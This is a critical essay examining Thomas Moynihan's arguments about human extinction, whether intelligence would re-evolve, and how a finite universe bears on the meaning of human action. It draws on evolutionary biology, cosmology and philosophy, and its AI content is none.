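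Darwin rejected that kind of built-in decline, but he too thought that extinct species had usually lost to better ones. Although he explained why a lost species never returns, he expected intelligence to evolve again if it were lost. In an 1860 letter he wrote that if every vertebrate except the reptiles died, reptiles would in "millions of ages" become as highly developed as mammals, and "possibly more intellectual".

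Victorian writers also used the idea that the losers deserved to lose to excuse the killing of indigenous peoples, which they described as an inevitable result of natural selection and therefore nobody's crime. Moynihan discusses this openly, along with its links to eugenics, which partly answers Harper's complaint about *X-Risk*. But he blames only those who excused extinction, not the eugenicists who wanted to *prevent* it, so the harder part of the complaint remains unanswered.

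The discovery of the asteroid impact made the dinosaurs look unlucky instead of unfit. Moynihan concludes that humans might never have evolved without the impact, and that success would not protect us from another one. He also gives a general reason why species do not come back. Hydrogen atoms are everywhere because they can form wherever conditions allow, but a kangaroo is a "historical thing", which can exist only after a particular series of earlier events, so there are no kangaroos on other planets.

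This argument works for species but not necessarily for abilities. An eye is also complex and has a long history, yet octopuses and vertebrates evolved camera-like eyes separately. *Homo sapiens*, like the kangaroo, is unlikely to evolve twice, but intelligence might be more like eyes. Much of the scientific dispute is about which comparison fits intelligence.

Moynihan's essay on speculative evolution for Big Think shows how rarely people imagined anything very different from themselves. In 1981, by his account, the Canadian palaeontologist Dale Russell made a life-sized model of what a dinosaur might have become without the asteroid. His "dinosauroid" had two legs, a big head and grasping hands, and he admitted in private letters that it made the world seem "a rather friendly place". The geologist Dougal Dixon replied in 1988 that surviving dinosaurs might have been cunning, but probably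 not in the way we are. The writer Grant Allen had been sceptical as early as the 1880s, when he asked why it seemed absurd that other living worlds "might go forever without rational inhabitants".

Moynihan's *The philosophers who predicted “ultimate” forms of consciousness*, published by Big Think, traces Russell's confidence to the American geologist James Dwight Dana, who studied crabs. Dana noticed that several groups of crustaceans had separately evolved larger heads and smaller abdomens, and in 1852 he named this trend "cephalization". He came to believe in a general law that all life tends towards brains. Moynihan answers that most living things are still bacteria and archaea, which have no brains.

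*Predicting the Future of Mind*, Moynihan's 2023 essay for The Philosopher, is about the history of ideas itself. Moynihan uses "mind" to mean the ability of each generation to correct and improve what it inherits. By this definition a large brain is not enough, and dolphins would have minds only if their culture accumulates improvements. The definition also makes clearer that human extinction would end a long chain of corrections that no newcomer could inherit. He asks how differently this chain might have run. He doubts that science would be unrecognisable if it started again, because evidence constrains it, but he suspects that some good theories remain out of reach because of the route thinkers happened to take.

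### Replaying the tape

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould posed the biological version of this question in *Wonderful Life* (1989). He asked whether anything like humans would appear if life could be rewound to the Cambrian period, some 520 million years ago, and run again. Gould thought it extremely unlikely. Simon Conway Morris, whose work on Cambrian fossils Gould had used, thinks the opposite. He argues that there are a limited number of ways to survive on Earth, so unrelated lineages repeatedly evolve the same solutions. If apes had not developed large brains and high intelligence, dolphins or crows might have.

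Nautilus' *If the World Began Again, Would Life as We Know It Exist?* (2014) describes an experiment that comes close to rewinding the tape. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski put identical *E. coli* bacteria into 12 flasks and let them evolve separately, freezing samples as he went. After about 31,500 generations, the bacteria in one flask began to feed on citrate, which the others could not use. His student Zachary Blount then thawed 72 earlier samples from that flask and let them evolve again. Four acquired the ability, all from samples frozen after generation 30,500. Earlier mutations had made the ability possible, though they were not enough to produce it on their own.

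Gould's supporters can point to the 11 flasks where the bacteria had not evolved the ability to eat citrate. Conway Morris replies that the experiment was too short and the flasks too simple, and that all the populations would evolve this ability eventually. His claim is hard to refute because he can always ask for more time, but life on a real planet has only a limited time to evolve.

Natural history offers evidence for both sides. Skeptic's *The Asteroid That Made a Mouse Into a Man* notes that ankylosaurs, which were dinosaurs, and glyptodonts, which were mammals, separately evolved heavy armour and clubbed tails. But The Conversation's *What if the dinosaurs hadn’t gone extinct?* points out that primates had a similar start in several parts of the world and produced humans only in Africa.

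Gould's main evidence was that human-like intelligence has evolved only once. Mussini (2023), in *Children of time*, notes that estimates of the number of alien civilisations often treat it as a one-off. But a single case is hard to interpret, because anyone asking how often intelligence evolves must live on a planet where it did, whether that happens on every living planet or on one in a trillion. And if large brains are recent, other lineages may not have had time to evolve them.

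In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter used the timing of our arrival to argue that intelligence almost never evolves. Humans appeared when most of the Earth's habitable period had passed. Carter saw no reason why the time evolution usually needs to produce intelligence should be close to the lifetime of a star like the Sun. If it were usually much shorter, we should have appeared early. He concluded that it is usually far longer, so the few planets that produce intelligence do so late. In his model, evolution must pass through several "hard steps", each so improbable that it would normally take longer than the planet remains habitable. If n such steps all occur within a habitable period of length T, the average time left after the last one is T/(n + 1). With a period of five billion years and one billion left, that suggests about four hard steps.

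Daniel Mills and colleagues dispute this in *A Reassessment of the "Hard-Steps" Model for the Evolution of Intelligent Life* (2025). They argue that life had to wait for the Earth itself to change. Animals, for example, could not evolve until there was enough oxygen, but may then have evolved fairly quickly. If so, humans arrived roughly when the planet first allowed it, without extraordinary luck. They also question whether the supposed hard steps happened only once. Other lineages may have taken the same step and died out, or the first to succeed may have left no room for later ones.

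If they are right, Carter's argument no longer gives a reason to think that human-like intelligence is intrinsically improbable. It could still be rare, because few planets may go through the necessary changes, and dolphins have not developed advanced technology despite having plenty of oxygen. The dispute weakens any confident claim that we are irreplaceable. Moynihan's case for protecting humanity can rest on the more modest point that anyone who treats extinction as a temporary setback is relying on a replacement, and nobody can show from the record of one planet that a replacement would come.

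## "The Bookends of Time": why a finite universe raises the stakes

If the universe lasted forever, minds like ours could be expected to appear again after humanity died out, however improbable they may be. *The Bookends of Time* describes how scientists became unable to assume this as they found that the Earth, each species and finally the universe have limited lifetimes. Moynihan argues that these limits make human actions matter more.

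The argument depends on distinguishing deep time, which is immense but finite, from eternity. People tend to confuse the two because they are equally hard to picture. But in a finite stretch of time, some possible events never happen and others happen only once.

### The four deaths

Moynihan starts with the child who realises, between the ages of six and ten, that she will die. Her own death is the first. The second is the extinction of humanity, the third is the ageing Sun's destruction of the Earth and its life, and the fourth is the end of the universe.

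The phrase "second death" comes from the anti-nuclear campaigner Jonathan Schell. In his TANK essay, Moynihan describes the first death as the killing of everyone now alive and the second as the loss of all the generations that would have followed. The Aeon version leaves out the unborn, so it treats extinction tomorrow and extinction in a billion years as the same "second death", although extinction tomorrow would rule out vastly more future lives. It also groups deaths that people might prevent with deaths that they probably cannot.

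### How eternity retreated

According to Moynihan, people tended to assume that time was endless in any region they could not yet observe. When they found that one region had a history, they moved the assumption to the next region out. This belief affected how people behaved. The Roman statesman Cicero, for example, saw little point in trying to leave a lasting legacy.

Unexplored countries were one such region. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes described a "state of nature" without government, and added that it was "never generally so, over all the world". He was answering readers who doubted that people had ever lived without government, and gave America as a place where some still did. Moynihan takes the remark more broadly than Hobbes meant it, as saying that places pass in and out of civilisation while the world as a whole never changes. Francis Bacon and Edmond Halley are better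 evidence for that idea, since both remarked that forgotten civilisations might already have made every new invention.

Early geologists expected to find today's species, including humans, in even the deepest rocks. But the oldest rocks held no fossils, and the skeletons in later rocks looked less familiar the deeper they lay. A skeleton described in 1726 as a human victim of Noah's flood turned out to be a giant salamander.

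In the 1770s the Comte de Buffon heated iron balls in his forge in Burgundy, timed how long they took to cool, and scaled the results up to a ball the size of the Earth. He concluded that the planet was 74,832 years old and would stay habitable for another 93,291 years, which makes 168,123 in all. (Moynihan writes that life began 35,983 years ago, but Buffon seems to have counted that figure from the planet's formation, which would put the first life 38,849 years ago.)

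The modern estimate of the Earth's age, about 4.5 billion years, is some 60,000 times Buffon's. Sunlight keeps the surface warm, not the planet's original heat, as Buffon assumed. The Sun has fuel for around 6 billion more years, according to Orbiter, but it is slowly brightening and will probably make the Earth too hot for life in one or two billion. If that takes one billion years, the Earth is already more than 80 per cent of the way to becoming uninhabitable. Buffon, who expected it to become too cold, put the figure at 45 per cent.

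Buffon thought the Earth had a limited lifetime, but he set no such limit on its species. In 1777 he considered what would happen if a disaster killed every living thing, and concluded that the same species would form again.

The Scottish geologist James Hutton then defended an endless Earth, writing that geologists find "no vestige of a beginning, – no prospect of an end". Moynihan objects to calling him the discoverer of deep time, because Hutton's Earth was limitless and never really changed. Hutton's sentence is only about what geologists can find, so it allows for a beginning that left no trace. But he also questioned the evidence that the Earth had once been lifeless, which supports Moynihan's reading.

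### Darwin's new role

Charles Darwin tied each species to its ancestors, a link missing from Buffon's account. After that, nobody could expect a lost species to form again from slime.

Moynihan gave Darwin less credit in his earlier work. In the timeline's entry for 1859, he mentions only that early evolutionary theory encouraged confidence in progress. In an interview with the Anti-Apocalyptus newsletter just after finishing *X-Risk*, he says Darwin was confident that our successors would be morally as well as physically better. The two accounts are compatible, since Darwin's theory ruled out the return of a lost species but his optimism made the loss seem less serious.

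Moynihan claims too much when he says Darwin established that a lost species will not return "anywhere, ever again". With endless worlds and endless time, its whole line of ancestors could recur, as Moynihan acknowledges later in the essay. Darwin once hinted at an evolutionary "fresh start" after the death of the Sun.

### From other planets to the whole universe

People could also believe that life on Earth was repeated on other planets. Moynihan argues that Blaise Pascal, who was terrified by the silence of infinite space, feared that it was crowded, not that it was empty. He takes Pascal to have imagined countless worlds with the same animals as ours, down to the mites, "without end and without cessation". But that phrase comes from a passage in which Pascal asks the reader to imagine universes *inside* a mite, each with its own Earth and its own mites, which contain further universes,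 and so on. Pascal was writing about the infinitely small, so the passage doesn't show what he thought lived on other planets. The theologian Henry More is a better example, because he did expect endless Earths, with an Adam and Eve on each.

The belief lasted into the twentieth century. In 1901 Arnold Taylor, an English clergyman, wrote to a science magazine, alarmed by a book suggesting that there might be no humans on other planets. Physicists had by then accepted that the Sun would die, but most people still thought the universe was ageless. As late as 1929 the Nobel-winning physicist Robert Millikan suggested that human development might still be going on in a billion years, on one Earth or another.

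In the 1920s Edwin Hubble observed that other galaxies are moving away from ours. The Belgian physicist Georges Lemaître traced the expansion backwards and in 1931 compared the universe to a fireworks display that we watch from a "well-chilled cinder". Fred Hoyle named this theory the Big Bang in a radio talk in 1949, but he didn't believe it. In his rival steady-state theory, the universe expands forever but always looks much the same, because new matter forms as galaxies move apart. Most cosmologists gave up the steady-state theory after radio astronomers detected the Big Bang's leftover radiation in the 1960s.

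The anthropologist Loren Eiseley saw in 1953 that a universe with a beginning, unlike an eternal one, did not allow "an infinity of time in which man might arise again and again". Scientists also had to explain how life began, since they could no longer suppose that it had always drifted as spores from dying solar systems to new ones. A young universe also provided a possible answer to the Fermi paradox, because the first space travellers might not have set out yet.

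Eiseley's conclusion holds only if the universe also has an end, or at least reaches a state in which nothing more can happen. A beginning limits how often something can already have happened, but it doesn't rule out endless repetition in the future. Rudolf Clausius had argued in the 1860s that the universe would reach such a state. In TANK, Moynihan writes that Clausius left no room for serious belief in endless renewal, but Millikan's remark of 1929 shows that even a leading physicist could still hope for it.

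### The argument from finite energy

Clausius's theory also supplies the last argument of *The Bookends of Time*. Energy is never destroyed, but it becomes less useful as it spreads out. A hot object next to a cold one can drive an engine, for example, but two objects at the same temperature cannot. From this Moynihan reasons as follows:

1. The universe contains a finite amount of usable energy.
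2. Every action uses some of it.
3. The number of actions that will ever take place is therefore finite.
4. Choosing one action means giving up another, and undoing it later takes yet more energy.
5. Every choice therefore leaves a permanent mark on the universe.
6. So what we do matters, and we should spend energy on what is beautiful and joyful instead of wasting it.

The third step doesn't follow from the first two. If each action used half as much energy as the one before, a finite supply would be enough for infinitely many actions, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never exceeds 1. In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson argued that life could do something like this in a universe that kept cooling, by thinking ever more slowly and hibernating for ever longer periods. Other physicists later replied that if dark energy, the unexplained cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, is constant,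 it stops the temperature from falling below a certain minimum. Each thought would then require at least a certain amount of energy. Moynihan's argument depends on a minimum of this kind, but he doesn't mention it.

The fifth step is true but proves little. It will always be a fact that Buffon heated his iron balls, but that would also be true in a universe with unlimited energy. A limited supply adds scarcity, since energy used for one thing is not available for another. Scarcity applies to boiling a kettle as much as to founding a hospital, and cruel acts are as permanent as kind ones. Moynihan accepts that even trifling choices leave a legacy, so he needs another way to tell which choices matter.

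He brings in beauty and joy at the sixth step, but they don't come from the physics. In TANK, Moynihan criticises the French writer Georges Bataille for a similar leap. Bataille saw that stars squander their energy and recommended that people do the same. Moynihan replies that nature owes us nothing and commands nothing. By the same rule, a shortage of energy is a reason to act only for people who already value what the energy could produce.

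The rule against waste also leads to much stranger ambitions than a well-spent life, such as capturing all the Sun's energy. The scientist J. D. Bernal noted in the 1920s that even if we used all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, we would waste all but one two-billionth of the Sun's output. He suggested building a giant sphere around the Sun to capture the rest, and the novelist Olaf Stapledon imagined a whole galaxy of stars surrounded by "light traps". Moynihan says the rule applies equally to modest and grandiose goals. Nearly all the energy at stake, however, is in the grandiose ones.

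### How secure the bookends are

Space could be infinite even if the past is finite. Astronomers cannot tell whether it is infinite or just very large. If it is infinite, and matter elsewhere is arranged with as much variety as it is here, then somewhere there are exact copies of the Earth. Infinitely many dice thrown at once produce every result as surely as one die thrown forever. Moynihan says people who want recurrence must now look to parallel universes and other exotic ideas, but infinite space is a much more ordinary possibility.

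Such copies would be too far away to help us or learn from us. They would trouble someone who wants to increase the total amount of good in the universe, because saving one Earth would not obviously change an infinite total. People who care about those living here would take no comfort in them.

The universe's end has also become less certain since 2025. According to Berkeley Lab's *New DESI Results Strengthen Hints That Dark Energy May Evolve* (2025), a huge map of galaxies suggests that dark energy may be changing over time. Abbott, Adamow and colleagues' *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (2026) combined several kinds of evidence and found a 3.0 sigma deviation from constant dark energy. Chance alone would produce a deviation that large about once in 370 times, and physicists usually require five sigma before they claim a discovery. The result also depends on the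 data and the model, and ranged from 2.1 to 3.7 sigma in Wang, Wang and Zhang's *Study of dynamical dark energy* (2026).

Experts disagree about how to interpret this. Schilling's *Dark energy could be fading* (2026) quotes Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, who is "very convinced", and the Cambridge cosmologist George Efstathiou, who is confident that the interpretation is wrong. In 2025, a team at Yonsei University in Seoul went further and suggested that the expansion was not accelerating at all, but they were mistaken, according to Mapping Ignorance's *The universe is still accelerating* (2026).

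Fading dark energy would not make the universe eternal and might shorten its life. In a model by Henry Tye of Cornell University and his colleagues, hypothetical particles called axions drive the present acceleration of the universe's expansion and mask a force that will eventually pull everything back together. Pearson (2026), in *We might finally know what came before the Big Bang*, reports that the contraction would begin in about 11 billion years and end in a "Big Crunch" some 8 billion years later. Space Daily's *After two decades in which standard cosmology favoured endless expansion* (2026) puts the universe's total lifespan in this model at 33.3 billion years. Like Buffon's figure of 168,123 years, this estimate depends on the model being correct.

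A universe that repeatedly collapsed and expanded would be a bigger problem for Moynihan, because recurrence would become possible again and the supply of usable energy might have no limit. Tye's model cannot predict what would follow the collapse. A beginning of time is also "no longer an indisputable scientific fact", according to Daniel Linford, another Aeon author, whom the blog Extinct quotes. Moynihan's claim that there will be "no reruns, no other Earths" goes further than the evidence.

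### Whether lasting effects make actions matter

In *The Absurd*, Nagel (1971) responded to the common claim that life is absurd because nothing we do now will matter in a million years. He argued that, by the same reasoning, nothing that happens in a million years matters now, including the fact that our actions will no longer matter. He added that if mattering now isn't enough to keep our lives from being absurd, mattering in a million years wouldn't help.

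That second reply counts against Moynihan as well as the pessimists. Permanently losing the energy used in a joyful afternoon doesn't make a worthless afternoon valuable, and any value such afternoons have, they had before anyone discovered thermodynamics. As Philosophy Break explains, Nagel instead located the absurdity in the conflict between how seriously we take our lives and our ability to step back and see how arbitrary they are. No discovery about the age of the universe would remove that conflict.

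In a post that Integral Options (2013) republished, the philosopher John Danaher finds Nagel's replies less convincing than they first appear, though he also considers the arguments they were meant to answer weak. Duration clearly matters to some projects. Someone who sets out to save a species, for example, has failed if it dies out a year later. This supports a more modest version of Moynihan's claim, that finitude makes some losses irreparable but does not create value.

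Even so, he exaggerates when he says that immortality would take away our agency. If a child dies, the prospect of an identical child in the far future doesn't help her or her parents, so people in an eternal universe would still have every reason to save her.

Uniqueness may be a better basis for significance than duration. *Our Cosmic Insignificance* (Kahane, 2013) argues that our significance depends on how much else of value the universe contains, not on its size. If we are the only intelligent life, we could be immensely significant, though Kahane thinks we cannot yet tell whether we are alone. Moynihan's case also depends on how often intelligence evolves, which nobody knows.

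Others draw very different lessons from the same finite universe. The astronomer Loeb, in *The Only Thing That Remains Constant Is Change*, recommends humility and kindness, because everything we have will be gone. According to the philosophy blog Love of All Wisdom (2024), inevitable extinction undermines any account of life's meaning that assumes humanity will continue forever. Moynihan relies instead on the "immortality of our influence", but after the fourth death nobody will be there to notice it. By then it can only mean that the universe would have had a different history without us.

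### The case for the long-term future

Moynihan makes a stronger case when he writes about the future that extinction would prevent. His essay for TANK describes how philosophers came to see how large that future could be. In 1874 Henry Sidgwick wrote that, for a utilitarian, allowing human extinction would be the greatest conceivable crime. In 1984 Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the biggest difference was between the two wars, rather than between peace and the first war as most people think, because the survivors of the first war could rebuild, and civilisation might then last another billion years.

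In 1929, the physicist James Jeans expected the Earth to stay habitable for a million million years. He wrote that if one postage stamp stands for 5,000 years of civilisation, the stamps for the years to come would make a pile higher than Mont Blanc. Parfit's billion years would reduce the pile to roughly the height of a house. That is still 200,000 stamps, so the argument doesn't depend on Jeans's figures.

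Moynihan is less fair to an opponent, the philosopher Sidney Hook. In 1958 Bertrand Russell argued that even a worldwide victory for totalitarianism would be better than nuclear annihilation, because despotism, unlike extinction, can be reversed. Hook replied that he found it hard to understand a duty to the unborn, as if millions of souls were waiting for their turn. If there were such souls, he added, they might find bodies elsewhere. Moynihan says Hook's own hope resembles theology, but Hook had just said that he did not share this theology and was evidently mocking it. Hook's real objection was that people who will never exist cannot be wronged. Moynihan doesn't answer this objection, and philosophers still disagree about it.

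In an interview with the Anti-Apocalyptus newsletter, Moynihan gives an argument that depends less on the number of future people. As long as each generation can keep correcting the last, people may discover important things that nobody can yet imagine. He concludes that "keeping history going" should come first, and links this to what Nick Bostrom calls option value, the benefit of not closing off choices too early. Extinction is irreversible, while survival leaves our descendants free to stop if they learn that humanity ought not to continue.

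This argument works whether or not the universe is finite, as long as extinction is irreversible for the period in which there is something left to learn. It also requires that later generations be free to act on what they discover. Russell assumed that despotism would always be reversible, but a regime with powerful enough technology might make itself permanent. History could then continue for a very long time without anyone being able to correct its mistakes.
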